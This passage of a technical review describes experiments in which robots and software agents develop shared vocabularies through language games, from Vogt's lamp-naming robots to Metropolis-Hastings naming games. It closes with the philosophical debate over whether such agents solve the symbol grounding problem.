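Only the last condition clearly damaged communication. Success rates in the other conditions did not differ significantly from the rate in the basic experiment. A hearer with fewer lamps in view is more likely to guess correctly, so the small rise in success with one lamp missing is not evidence of a better lexicon.

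With the lamps closer together, the robots could still tell them apart in about 91% of their discrimination games, almost the same as before, but they had trouble agreeing on names for them. The chance rate is about 19% after the same correction for undetected topics as in the basic experiment. Vogt put it at 28.5%, which would mean that the robots did no better than guessing. The last column hardly changed. The robots seem to have learned nearly as much as usual, and to have failed more often because the topic was missing from the hearer's context.

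But Vogt warned that this result is hard to interpret. With the lamps so close together, the strongest reading often came from the wrong sensor, so the software's check on whether the robots had chosen the same lamp gave them unreliable feedback. The same check produced the success rate and the maximum, so both may be wrong. Discrimination games do not use this check, which may be why their results did not get worse.

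### Why two robots rarely share a whole context

The maximum was highest with worn gears, apparently because the robots turned more slowly and detected the lamps better. New gears brought it back down to 79%. The higher maximum did not improve communication, probably because robots with the basic settings learned so slowly that they were far below it. It would have mattered more in the tuned experiment, where the robots came close to their maximum.

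A slower turn or a better sensor can reduce each robot's own mistakes, but the two robots still view the lamps from different positions. Two lamps may merge into a single segment from one robot's position but not from the other's, and a lamp close to one robot may be too far away for the other to detect.

Small individual errors also add up. Suppose each robot detects each of four lamps 90% of the time, and that errors are independent. The hearer will then detect the speaker's topic in 90% of games. But the robots will agree on whether a particular lamp is present only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and on all four lamps only 0.82⁴ = 45% of the time. In most games, then, they would be looking for categories that distinguish the topic from different sets of lamps.

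### Naming objects that change their appearance

Cameras detect objects more reliably than Vogt's light sensors did, but two cameras can still produce different descriptions of the same object. Loetzsch (2014), in *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, measured these differences with two Sony humanoid robots that looked at the same scenes from different positions. Each scene contained two to four objects, such as boxes, buckets and stuffed animals, and the vision software described every object with seven numbers. The table shows how closely the two robots' numbers matched over 532 recorded scenes.

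| Feature | Correlation between the robots |
|---|---|
| Two measures of colour | 0.98 each |
| Brightness | 0.85 |
| Height | 0.81 |
| Width | 0.68 |
| Distance in front of the robot | 0.45 |
| Position to the left or right | 0.20 |

Measurements of an object's height, width and position varied for different reasons. Height is much the same from every side, so errors in height came mostly from noise and uncertainty about the robot's own posture. Width depends on which side of the object faces the camera, and position depends almost entirely on where the robot stands. Better cameras would therefore help with height, but much less with width or position.

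In the first experiment on these recordings, agents had to agree on a name for each of ten objects. An agent stored *prototypical views*, each a typical set of the seven numbers, and created a new one when two objects in the same scene were closest to the same existing view. It linked each view to an *individual*, its internal record of one object, and each individual to a name. The agents played a guessing game in which the speaker pointed out the right object after a mistake. As in Vogt's experiments, one agent simulated pointing by sending coordinates to the other.

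Ten agents communicated with a success rate above 95%, but each represented the ten objects as about 17 individuals. A red block standing upright can look more like an orange block standing upright than like itself lying down, so the agents often treated two views of an object as two objects. This is Vogt's problem of object constancy again, and it meant that many of the agents' words named a view of an object instead of the object itself.

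Loetzsch then let the agents use the vision software to track objects as they moved. If an agent tracked a standing block into the next scene, where it was lying down, the agent merged its two individuals for those views. The number of individuals fell from 17 to 11, close to the correct number. Success also fell, to about 90%, mainly because agents that had merged two views used one name where others still used two. Agents could also merge views that did not always belong to the same object.

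In another version, an agent merged two individuals if it had successfully used the same name for both. This reduced the number of individuals only to 15, but success stayed above 95%. As Vogt had argued, words helped the agents recognise an object as the same one, but seeing the object move helped much more. Steels, Loetzsch and Spranger (2016) note in *A boy named Sue* that children also take years to develop the knowledge and skills that proper names require.

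Loetzsch also had the agents use a form of lateral inhibition found in Vogt's robots, weakening a word's other meanings after each success. The agents changed their vocabularies more often under this rule. Without it, they could keep one name for several views of an individual, while still weakening competing names for that individual.

### Words for what an object looks like

Agreement was much harder when the agents had to name properties, such as being tall or red. Loetzsch first gave the speaker and hearer the same robot's view of each scene, and after 10,000 games they hardly ever failed. When each agent used its own robot's view, success fell to between 60% and 70%, depending on how the agents formed categories, and their vocabularies hardly converged. The objects, the learning rules and the number of agents were the same, so the different views must have caused the worse results.

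These disagreements also gave the agents misleading feedback. In one game, both agents used "wofoza" for objects in the upper half of the height range, but the game failed because the hearer measured the object as shorter, so both agents lowered the score of a meaning they shared. In another, the speaker and hearer linked "renefi" to different features, but both meanings happened to fit the same object, so the agents strengthened meanings that did not match.

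The agents learned which features they could rely on. Their categories for colour ended up with the highest scores, and those for width and position with the lowest. An agent had no access to the other robot's readings, so it could only have learned this from which words worked.

Loetzsch raised success to about 90% by changing how a word's meaning was defined. In the earlier version, each meaning either fitted an object or did not. He replaced this with a set of weighted categories for each word, and the hearer chose the object that matched the set best. "Wedilo", for example, came to combine two colour categories with one for darkness, and described dark pink or purple objects. If the hearer's camera made such an object look a little too bright, the hearer could still identify it by its colour.

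These agents received four ready-made categories for each feature, while the earlier ones had to form their own, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the more flexible meanings. But some benefit from flexible meanings would fit the agents' behavior, since they began to understand each other long before they agreed on what their words meant.

### Words that depend on where the speaker stands

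Two robots can disagree about words such as "left" even if their sensors are perfect. In *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, Steels and Loetzsch (2008) studied this problem with two AIBOs, Sony's four-legged robots. The robots walked around until each could see the other and a ball. An experimenter then pushed the ball a short distance, and one robot described the movement to the other. The description had to distinguish this movement from earlier ones. As in the humanoid experiments, several software agents took turns using the two bodies.

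An agent could choose from twelve features, such as where the ball stopped and how its direction from the robot changed. Only the distance it rolled is the same from every viewpoint. The agents began without categories or words, and Steels and Loetzsch compared four conditions:

| What the agents could use | Success |
|---|---|
| One camera for both agents | About 90% |
| Their own cameras | Under 10% |
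| Their own cameras, and the view from the other robot's position | About 90% |
| The same, with words for whose view they were using | Slightly lower at first, then similar |

To work out the other robot's view, an agent has to know where that robot is and which way it is facing. If the other robot is at (a, b) and has turned by an angle θ relative to the agent, a ball at (x, y) has these coordinates from the other robot's position:

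x′ = (x − a) cos θ + (y − b) sin θ

y′ = −(x − a) sin θ + (y − b) cos θ

Here x is the distance ahead and y is the distance to the left. Suppose the robots face each other two metres apart, so that a = 2, b = 0 and θ = 180°. A ball one metre ahead of the first robot and half a metre to its left is at (1, 0.5). For the second robot, the ball is at (1, −0.5), one metre ahead and half a metre to the right.

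In the third condition, the hearer did not know whose view the speaker had used, so it tried both and kept the one from which the description made sense. In the fourth, the agents had to express the viewpoint too. They invented "pugiza" for the speaker's view and "gugita" for the hearer's, so "gugita tenafa" meant that the ball had moved left from the hearer's point of view. Some words combined a viewpoint with a direction. Steels and Loetzsch observe that "come" and "go" do the same in English. Because the speaker expressed the viewpoint, the hearer had far fewer views to work out.

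The success rates overstate how closely the agents agreed on meanings. The topic was always the latest movement, so the hearer knew in advance what the speaker was describing, as in Vogt's observational game. A game succeeded if the hearer knew the words and could find a meaning for them that was true of this movement and not of earlier ones. In one successful game, "ganagu" meant "ends on the right" to the speaker and "moves to the right" to the hearer.

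The comparison between conditions is still convincing because the criterion was the same in all of them. The agents almost completely failed to form a shared vocabulary when their robots stood in different positions, but they succeeded when they knew where the other robot was standing. Steels and Loetzsch built in the ability to calculate the other robot's view, so the experiment does not show how an agent might acquire that ability.

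### Learning posture words in front of a mirror

To follow the instruction "raise your left arm", a robot must link it to a movement of its own body, and to give the instruction, it must link it to how the resulting posture looks on another robot. A robot senses its own posture internally but sees another robot's, so it has to connect two different kinds of information before one word can cover both.

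In *How Experience of the Body Shapes Language About Space*, Steels and Spranger (2009) used a mirror to let robots learn how their own postures look. The robots were QRIOs, small humanoids made by Sony. An experimenter taught each robot ten postures by moving its limbs, and the robot stored the joint angles needed to repeat them. It then took up each posture in front of the mirror. The vision software separated its upper body from the background and described the outline with seven numbers that did not change with the outline's size or position in the image. The robot stored a typical set of these numbers for each posture.

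The robots then played an *action game*. The speaker named a posture, the hearer tried to adopt it, and the speaker checked whether the result looked right. If it did not, the speaker demonstrated the posture. Ten agents, again sharing robot bodies, passed 90% success after 1,000 games and reached 100% after about 2,000, or 400 games per agent.

In another experiment, the agents had no mirror and had to learn through the game which movements produced which postures. If a hearer responded to a word with a posture the speaker accepted, it learned that its movement produced the posture the speaker wanted to see. If the speaker rejected the posture, it demonstrated the right one, and the hearer learned what the posture named by the word looked like. Five agents needed about 4,000 games to reach 100% success with five postures. Each agent played about 1,600 games, four times as many as with the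 mirror, to learn half as many postures.

The mirror helped because all the robots had the same shape. A robot could recognise another robot's raised arm by adjusting for the difference in viewpoint and comparing the arm with its own reflection. A mirror would be less useful to a robot talking to a person, or to a child learning from an adult, because the two bodies have different proportions.

Steels and Spranger also tested whether categories that came from the body could apply to objects. English speakers use posture words this way when they say that a bottle stands on a table or a sheet of paper lies on it. Using a different kind of humanoid robot, Steels and Spranger had agents develop posture words and then use the same words to pick out objects, such as an upright cone or a block lying on its side. The agents switched to the object game without any drop in success or any further learning.

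This is the clearest case here of categories coming from the body, since the agents had formed them by watching themselves move. But when they applied the words to objects, they compared only outlines and did not use joint angles or the effort of standing up. A robot that had only seen pictures of others standing and lying down might therefore have done as well.

### Posture and word learning in infants

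In 2015, Morse, Benitez and colleagues, including Cangelosi, tested whether posture helps a learner connect a word with an object. They ran the same kind of experiment with an iCub robot and with 16-month-old infants, and reported the results in *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*. The robot learned from an experimenter who already knew the word, so it did not have to negotiate a vocabulary.

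The basic task is named after the psychologist Dare Baldwin. The learner repeatedly sees one object on its left and another on its right. The experimenter then draws its attention to one side, with neither object in view, and says "modi". The learner sees the objects in their usual places again, and then the experimenter puts them together in a new place and tests which one the learner takes to be the modi. The word and object never appear together, so the learner has to connect them through the place where it was looking.

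The robot's neural network had separate groups of units for words, visual features and posture (the joint angles of its eyes, head and torso). The word units and visual units were not directly connected. If the robot turned left to look at a ball, the network linked the ball's features to that posture. If the robot was facing left again when it heard "modi", the network linked the word to the same posture. When the robot later heard "modi", activity spread from the word to the posture and then to the ball's features, and the robot reached for the ball wherever the ball was.

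Morse and colleagues also changed the learner's posture when they named the object. A learner that sat for the rest of the training stood for the naming, and vice versa. In an *interference task*, they named an object while it was visible in the place where the learner had previously seen the other object. Each robot condition had 20 runs with newly initialised networks, and each infant condition had 16 infants. A learner choosing at random would be right half the time.

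| Condition | Robot | Infants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task, same posture | 71% | 71% |
| Basic task, objects swapped sides in the first two presentations | 46% | Not tested |
| Basic task, different posture during naming | 42% | 41% |
| Interference task, same posture | 42% or 36% | Significantly below chance |
| Interference task, different posture during naming | 61% | Not significantly different from chance |

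The article gives both figures for the robot in the interference task. The robot and the infants did significantly better than chance only in the first condition.

Changing posture had opposite effects in the two tasks, as the model predicts. In the basic task, posture was the only connection between the word and the object, so changing it broke the connection. In the interference task, the learner's posture linked the word to the wrong object, so changing it helped. The improvement was statistically significant for the infants. The robot's improvement was weaker, and the reported statistic would be significant only in a one-tailed test, which is a test for a difference in one direction only.

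This pattern is better evidence than the matching percentages because it appeared at both of the learning rates that Morse and colleagues tried on the robot. They report that the robot and infants were within two percentage points of each other in each shared condition, but that comparison uses only the lower rate. The pattern also counts against the idea that standing up merely distracted the infants, since a distraction should have made them worse at both tasks.

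The match does not prove that infants store words and objects in the way the robot did. The robot's network had no direct connection between a word and an object, but an infant could have one and still use posture as an extra clue. Standing up also changes what the infant sees and feels, and may make the naming seem like a separate event. That could weaken the link between word and object in the basic task and reduce confusion in the interference task, even if posture is not central to memory. Morse and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible and leave open whether posture plays the same role in adults.

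## What it takes to do this on robots in ordinary surroundings

In the posture experiment, the iCub learned one word from a person who already knew it. Two robots that have to build a vocabulary from nothing need thousands of games, and each game takes time on real hardware.

### The cost of a live game

Vogt calculated how long the games would take with his two LEGO robots. A game took about a minute and a half if the robots first had to find each other, so a single run of 5,000 games would take 125 hours, or 25 days at five useful hours a day, which he considered optimistic. Bringing the robots together by hand and letting them play about ten games in a row would cut this to five days. The tuned experiment had ten runs of 10,000 games for each setting, so at a minute and a half per game, one setting would have taken 500 working days.

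The robots' batteries lasted one hour, and when they ran out, the robots lost everything they had learned unless someone had saved it. Power cables would have prevented this but were cumbersome. Vogt also spent much of his time repairing the robots, and any software bug could mean restarting a run. All this made replaying recordings on a PC much more practical.

A recording preserves what each robot sensed from where it stood, including the noise, the lamps that merged into one and the lamps that only one robot detected. These details are hard to invent, and Vogt thought the spread of his sensor readings showed one reason a real environment seems impossible to simulate.

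A live robot that fails to understand could move closer or look again, but a lamp missing from a recording stays missing however often the PC replays it. Random replay also mixes early and late recordings, so the robots never have to adapt to a draining battery or worn gears. A misunderstanding has no consequences for them, because they can't act on what they hear. Vogt warned researchers to choose carefully how much processing they move off the robots. If the experiment loses its connection to a body in a real place, he wrote, they would be better off with a simulation.

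### Finding the objects

Vogt's robots viewed an easy scene of four lamps in black cylinders, but about one segment in five had no match in the other robot's view. In a kitchen, a cup may hide half a plate, and a robot must work out that the cup's handle belongs to the cup. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) notes that researchers already needed more robust models when they moved the naming game from simulation to the real world.

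Two of the most thorough recent experiments begin after this step, and neither used robots. In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (2024), Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues used computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, which vision software had already separated and described with 20 numbers each. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues gave their agents up to ten things to choose from, but in the hardest tests each thing was a whole photograph.

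A robot today could outline the objects in front of it with ready-made software far better than anything Vogt had. But two robots in different places could still produce different lists of objects. In both experiments, speaker and hearer always had the same list, so the results do not show whether a vocabulary would form if their lists differed.

### Different and faulty sensors

Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested what happens when agents sense the same objects differently. Their agents played a guessing game with three to ten objects in view. After a mistake, the speaker pointed to the right object. The software simulated this pointing by giving the hearer its own readings for that object.

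An agent stores three numbers per sensor for each word: a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight ω for how much the sensor matters. The fit between a word and an object with readings x is

fit = Σ (ωᵢ / Σω) × exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

The agents also learned to name wines from chemical measurements. One agent's word "zapose" came to depend only on sugar, with a typical value of 12.3 grams per litre and a spread of 1.4. A wine with 12.3 grams fits the word with a score of 1, and one with 13.7 grams scores exp(−1), or 0.37. When an agent uses a word successfully, it raises the weights of the sensors that best separate the topic from the other objects and lowers the rest. Each agent can therefore base the same word on whichever of its own sensors work best.

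The table shows how ten agents did with the simple shapes after a million games. Coherence is how often the hearer would have chosen the same word as the speaker.

| Condition | Success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| All agents have the same 20 sensors | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| All agents have the same 10 sensors | 99.6% | 92.8% |
| Each agent has its own random 10 of the 20 | 85.6% | 59.0% |
| Each agent loses a random 10 halfway through | 90.0% | 66.6% |
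| Each agent's sensors are permanently miscalibrated | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Each agent's sensors shift by a small amount every game | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| Each agent's sensors shift by a large amount every game | 87.0% | 46.6% |

Having fewer sensors did little harm as long as all the agents had the same ones. When each agent had its own set of ten, two agents shared only five on average, and coherence fell much further than success. An agent can learn to understand a word but still choose another that better suits its own sensors.

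Permanent miscalibration made no difference, because an agent whose sensor always reads too high learns a higher typical value and never compares readings with other agents. Agents that lost ten sensors halfway through did better than those that had never had them, so a vocabulary from before the damage was still useful afterwards. Agents that lost only one sensor had no such advantage.

The results for shifting sensors are less reassuring than they look. Botoko Ekila and colleagues describe a program that drew one shift per sensor at the start of each game, so it moved that sensor's readings by the same amount for every object in the scene. This could make a whole scene brighter than usual without changing which object was brightest. Robots that look from different positions also make errors that differ from object to object, which this test did not include.

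### Choosing among many objects

With more objects in view, a hearer can mistake more of them for the topic, and a word that fits the topic well may also fit another object. Toquebiau and colleagues dealt with this by having the speaker consider the other objects before choosing a word.

Their agents are small neural networks that turn objects and words into lists of numbers and calculate how similar any object is to any word. The speaker scores each word roughly as follows:

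score = similarity to the topic − highest similarity to any other object

Suppose one word has a similarity of 5 to the topic and 4.8 to another object, while a second word has similarities of 3 and 0. The first word fits the topic better, but it scores only 0.2, the difference between its two similarities. The second scores 3, so the speaker will probably choose it. Vogt's discrimination game has the same purpose, but a category in that game either excludes the other objects or fails, whereas this score measures how well a word separates the topic from them.

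Toquebiau and colleagues trained ten agents for two million games. The hearer had to pick one photograph out of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On new photographs, the agents succeeded 97.4% of the time with celebrity faces and 96.5% with everyday scenes. When speakers ignored the other photographs and chose words only by their similarity to the topic, success fell to 38.1% for faces and 9.7% for everyday scenes, the latter no better than guessing.

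The agents also had to take turns speaking and listening to develop a common language. In the main experiment, two agents chose the same word for the same photograph of a face 83% of the time. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, this fell to 14%, although communication still succeeded 89% of the time because the listeners had learned each speaker's private vocabulary. When agents switch roles, copying the words they hear helps them be understood when they speak, and the training also rewarded this copying directly.

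The words did not correspond neatly to human ones. One was associated with faces that were smiling, young and blond, and another with faces that were male, grey-haired and not young. Such words may be enough to pick one face out of ten, but a person would have trouble working out what they mean.

Toquebiau and colleagues gave the agents a fixed set of 100 words, so the agents never had to invent one. The speaker and hearer also received the same numbers for each photograph, from the same vision network. This removes the differences in perception that Vogt's robots had, although the experiment makes the choice harder than it was for them.

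### How many games are affordable

Vogt's pace of a minute and a half per game gives a sense of what these experiments would cost on robots like his.

| Experiment | Agents | Games | Time at Vogt's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt, one run of the basic experiment | 2 | 5,000 | 125 hours |
| *Lexical discovery in unknown environments*, ten things to name | 20 | About 4,600 | About 114 hours |
| Botoko Ekila and colleagues | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.9 years without a break |
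| Toquebiau and colleagues | 10 | 2,000,000 | 5.7 years without a break |

Modern robots would be faster, and ten robots could play five games at once. At ten seconds a game, a million games would still take them about 23 days. They would not need that many games to communicate reasonably well, since the agents of Botoko Ekila and colleagues reached about 90% success after 50,000 games.

Learning an existing language takes less time than creating one. Toquebiau and colleagues added a newcomer to populations of 100 agents that had learned to name colours. The newcomer needed fewer than 5,000 games to understand them 95% of the time when the population agreed closely on its words, and about 10,000 when it agreed less.

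The language-model agents in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments* needed only about 460 games each, even with ten things to name. Their task was easier in one respect, because both agents saw the same picture and only had to produce the same word for it. They also had a large head start, because every agent used the same copy of CLIP, a vision network trained on about 400 million captioned images. CLIP always gives the same result for the same picture, and an agent treated two pictures as showing the same thing if their similarity in CLIP was at least 0.9.

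Two robots looking at a rock from opposite sides would get different pictures. If the similarity fell below 0.9, a robot might mistake the rock for a new object and give it a second name. The agents played few games partly because they did not face this problem and partly because people had already captioned 400 million images.

### Agreeing without an observer

In all these experiments, software that knew the right answer told the agents whether they had succeeded. Robots in a kitchen have no such observer. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, describe a game that needs no feedback. Instead, the hearer judges every word it hears against its own perception. The game has four steps:

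1. Both agents look at the same object, and each turns what it sees into a short list of numbers, its percept z.
2. The speaker says a word. It picks the word at random, but words that fit its percept better have a higher chance.
3. The hearer already has a word for this object. It compares how well the two words fit its own percept, then either adopts the speaker's word or keeps its own.
4. After doing this for every object, the hearer adjusts its categories to the words it now uses, and the agents swap roles.

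Each agent has one category per word, with a centre and a spread. P(z | w) is how likely an object called w would be to give the agent the percept z. If the speaker proposes w_S and the hearer's current word is w_H, the hearer accepts the proposal with probability

r = min(1, P(z_H | w_S) / P(z_H | w_H))

where z_H is the hearer's percept. It always accepts a word that fits at least as well as its own. If the new word fits half as well, it accepts half the time, and if it fits a tenth as well, one time in ten.

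The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Here the distribution is the probability of each word given what both agents perceive:

P(w | z_S, z_H) ∝ P(w) × P(z_S | w) × P(z_H | w)

Neither agent can calculate this, because neither knows the other's percept. But the algorithm requires only a ratio. Its numerator is the probability of the new word multiplied by the chance that the speaker would have proposed the old one, and its denominator is the reverse:

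[P(w_S) P(z_S | w_S) P(z_H | w_S) × P(w_H) P(z_S | w_H)] / [P(w_H) P(z_S | w_H) P(z_H | w_H) × P(w_S) P(z_S | w_S)]

The terms involving the speaker's percept cancel, leaving P(z_H | w_S) / P(z_H | w_H), which the hearer can compute alone. The speaker's perception still matters because it determines how often the speaker proposes each word.

An example with two equally common words shows that this works. Suppose the speaker's percept favours word 1 by 9 to 1, while the hearer's favours word 2 by 2 to 1. The combined evidence favours word 1 by 9 to 2, so the agents should use it 82% of the time. In the game, a hearer with word 2 hears word 1 in 90% of turns and accepts it half the time, so it switches in 45% of turns. A hearer with word 1 hears word 2 in 10% of turns and always accepts it, so it switches in 10% of turns. The switches in each direction balance when the hearer has word 1 in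 45/55 of turns, which is again 82%.

Taniguchi and colleagues proved that the whole game, including the changes to the agents' categories, is a version of this algorithm. The result holds only approximately for the agents in their experiments, which used neural networks to process images.

In the first experiment, two agents named 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and one of them saw every image rotated by 45 degrees. In the second, they named 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable, with a rotation of 25 degrees. They had ten words both times. In the table, *agreement* (the kappa coefficient) is 1 if the agents always use the same word and about 0 if they match only by chance. *Category accuracy* (the adjusted Rand index) is 1 if an agent's groups match the real kinds exactly and about 0 if the groups are random. Where the two agents' scores differed, the table gives both.

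| How the hearer responds | Digits: agreement | Digits: accuracy | Fruit: agreement | Fruit: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the acceptance rule | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| Accepts every word | 0.81 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52, 0.50 |
| Hears nothing | 0.04 | 0.65, 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| One program sees both percepts | – | 0.81 | – | 0.74 |

The agents that followed the rule did about as well as a single program with access to both agents' percepts. They also formed better categories than agents that never communicated, although nobody had told them which images belonged together. Each agent's words gave the other some information about how the object looked from a second angle.

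In the fruit experiment, agents that accepted every word ended up with worse categories than agents that heard no words, because they had to copy a partner whose own categories were still poor. Ambiguous words also stayed in use in Vogt's observational game, where the hearer knew the topic and had no way to reject a word. The acceptance rule gives the hearer a reason to reject a word without adding feedback.

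### What the game takes for granted

The rule works only if both agents are attending to the same object, and the software guaranteed this. The agents' viewpoints also differed only mildly, since rotating a photograph doesn't hide anything or bring another side into view. The agents had exactly as many words as there were kinds of object. They also needed 470,000 namings, since each of the two agents named all 2,350 fruit photographs in each of 100 rounds.

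*From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) reports a later experiment with more realistic viewpoints, in which two agents named ten scanned objects that virtual cameras showed from different angles. The acceptance rule again gave better agreement and better categories than accepting every word. A program with access to both agents' percepts reached even higher agreement, but its categories were not detectably better. All these scores are for views the agents had trained on, so they do not measure how well the words would carry over to new objects.

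The same article explains mathematically why looking at the same object helps. Suppose each of two agents gets a reddish percept half the time. If they look at unrelated objects, both will get one 25% of the time. If they look at the same object, this might rise to 45%. The strength of the connection is

log [P(z₁, z₂) / (P(z₁) P(z₂))] = log (0.45 / 0.25) ≈ 0.59

If the world contains distinct kinds of object, much of this connection comes from the kind an object belongs to, and a shared word can stand for that kind. But the argument assumes that two agents are attending to the same object and does not explain how they come to do so. Pointing, gaze and the wish to communicate remain for future work, as do tests in which the agents sometimes look at different things.

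The acceptance rule might offer some protection in such a test. If the speaker names an apple while the hearer is looking at a lemon, the speaker's word will fit poorly with what the hearer sees, and the hearer will probably keep its own word. But early on, when the hearer has the most to learn, its categories are too vague to rule much out, so it would accept many wrong words. Vogt's robots, which could not point reliably, would have faced this problem from the first game.

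The experiments with digits, fruit and scanned objects used no physical robot. An earlier study of two communicating agents, *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021), came closer by using data from a real robot arm. The arm had photographed objects, shaken them to record their sound, and gripped them with pressure sensors in its hand. The two agents received data on 40 kinds of object. As with Vogt's recordings, the sensor readings were real, but the agents could not pick up an object again to check a word.

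*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) extends the naming game to more than two agents. Work on robot teams has a similar gap between simulation and hardware. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), simulated agents learn signals that help them coordinate in space, and the paper lists a trial on physical robots as a key next step.

### Robots that get their words from people

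Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, used the example of a robot that hands someone a cup after hearing "give me the cup". They wanted robots to learn to do this as children do, by building up concepts and words from experience, but thought that robots at the time could not learn well enough. Robots can now carry out many such requests, but they do not acquire their words as children do.

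Many of these robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction as input and produces movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from a vast number of images and texts, so it connects the word "cup" with how cups look. They then train it on recordings of robots carrying out instructions, often steered by a person. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, produces a movement as a short series of numbers, the same way it produces words. The words and categories come from the people who wrote the texts and captions, not from negotiation between robots.

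Giving robots the same pretrained model avoids much of what made Vogt's experiments slow. The robots start with the same word for a cup, so they have no rival words to eliminate. The training images show cups from many sides and in many messy rooms, which helps with changing viewpoints and clutter. People can also understand the robots from the start. But the robots depend on a vocabulary they had no part in making, as Cangelosi and Riga's imitator did.

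Some of the difficulties in a conversation remain. A robot that hears "the cup on the left" still has to work out whose left the speaker means, and two robots with different models may classify the same object differently, one as a cup and the other as a bowl. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi (2011) asked researchers who thought the problem was solved why nobody had built a robot that learns language as children do. These robots still don't learn that way. A vision-language-action model learns from far more text than any child hears, and does most of its learning before it has a body to control.

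*Lexical discovery in unknown environments* argues that robots run by language models will still need to coin words, because current systems assume that everything they meet already has a name. Its example is a group of robots that finds a strange mineral formation in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. In the experiment, agents named AI-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts, and linked each new word to the English words closest to it in CLIP to give people a rough idea of its meaning.

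The need is probably narrower than this example suggests. A robot that knows English can call something "the blue spiral rock near the vent", much as Harnad's learner could understand "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Robots can also send each other photographs or coordinates, which Vogt withheld from his robots for the experiment. A new word becomes useful when the same thing comes up so often that describing it each time is a waste of time, or when the connection is too slow for pictures. People could also supply the word. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), the experimenters introduce artificial words, and the agents have to agree on what each one covers.

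Robots have the most reason to coin words for properties that they can sense and people cannot, such as a pattern of vibration in a failing machine. Human language may have no word or good description for such a property, and robots with different sensors could not just exchange readings. The agents of Botoko Ekila and colleagues coined similar words for credit card payments, working from data in which a statistical procedure had replaced the original details with abstract numbers. One of their words, "bogezi", refers to payments for which one of these numbers falls within a narrow range. The agents could use it to pick out a payment, but a person who read its definition would not know what kind of payment it meant.

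## Whether the agents' words mean anything to the agents

When one of Vogt's robots said "tyfo", the other usually picked out the lamp L1, so an onlooker could say the word meant L1. But Harnad asked how a word could mean something to the system that uses it, not just to the people watching. Vogt and Steels each concluded that their experiments had solved the symbol grounding problem, though in different senses, and philosophers have disputed both conclusions.

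### Two claims that the problem is solved

Vogt's argument rests on his definition of a symbol as a form, a meaning and a referent that belong together. He counts a category as a meaning only once a robot uses it to communicate. In a successful game, the speaker goes from a lamp to a category to a word, and the hearer goes from the word to a category of its own and then to the same lamp. Each robot has then connected a form, a meaning and a referent. Vogt concluded that the robots had solved the physical symbol grounding problem, at least in this arena and assuming they could establish joint attention and give each other feedback.

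Vogt left open whether the robots have meaning in the philosophical sense, which people often explain through consciousness or *intentionality*, the property of being about something. In response to Searle's Chinese room, he argued that a robot is more than a computer running a program, because events in the world affect its sensors and therefore its internal states. He also criticised Searle for ignoring learning, and asked whether someone who had been in the room since birth might come to understand Chinese.

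Searle did not think sensors would make a computer understand its symbols. The man in his room could receive the numbers 0.03, 0.99, 0.03 and 0.05 from a robot's light sensors, look them up and send out the word "tyfo" without knowing that the numbers came from a lamp. To him they would be just more symbols. Vogt's PC was in much the same position when it replayed the recordings. But its numbers did come from lamps, and a different lamp would have produced different numbers. The entries in Harnad's dictionary have no such connection to the world. The dispute is over whether such a connection is enough for meaning.

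In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) based his claim on what agents can do for themselves. For him, a word is grounded if the agent has a procedure for deciding whether the word's concept applies to something in front of it. Robots had such procedures by the early 1970s, when the robot Shakey could follow an instruction to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid, but its programmers had worked out what would count as "big" and as a "pyramid". Steels did not think that learning from labelled examples solved the problem either, because people choose the examples and take the concepts from a human language. He thought agents would have to create both the concepts and the words themselves.

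Steels's main example was a guessing game about colour samples on a table. The agents began with no colour categories or words, made new ones when they needed them, and adjusted them according to how well they worked. A population of 20 agents succeeded in almost every game. He argued that the agents had to create and coordinate their own categories and words to do this, and that nobody had programmed or taught them any.

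Searle compared intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, which he thought depended on a particular biochemistry. Steels replied that photosynthesis can take place in many materials, and that an explanation of meaning should describe how the parts of a system work together.

Steels's argument does not fully apply to Vogt's results, because Steels requires agents with bodies that act without human intervention once the experiment has started. Vogt brought his robots together by hand, and in the main experiments a PC did the learning from recordings.

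### A test that rules out borrowed meanings

In 2005, the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's and Vogt's. They judged each by what they call the *zero semantical commitment condition*, which has three parts:

- The agent must not have any meanings built in.
- Nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside.
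- The agent may have other resources, such as sensors and learning procedures, as long as these do not already contain meanings.

Taddeo and Floridi concluded that all eight proposals failed. They accepted that such systems might work in practice, but thought the designers had presupposed the ability they were trying to explain.

Taddeo and Floridi object mainly to Vogt's definition of a symbol. A robot's memory contains only strings of signs, such as 0s and 1s. They argue that these signs have a form, a meaning and a referent only for an interpreter that already understands them, and that Vogt cannot treat the robot as this interpreter without assuming what he set out to show. They found this assumption stated openly in his 2002 paper, where he wrote that "robots, once they can construct semiotic symbols, do so meaningfully".

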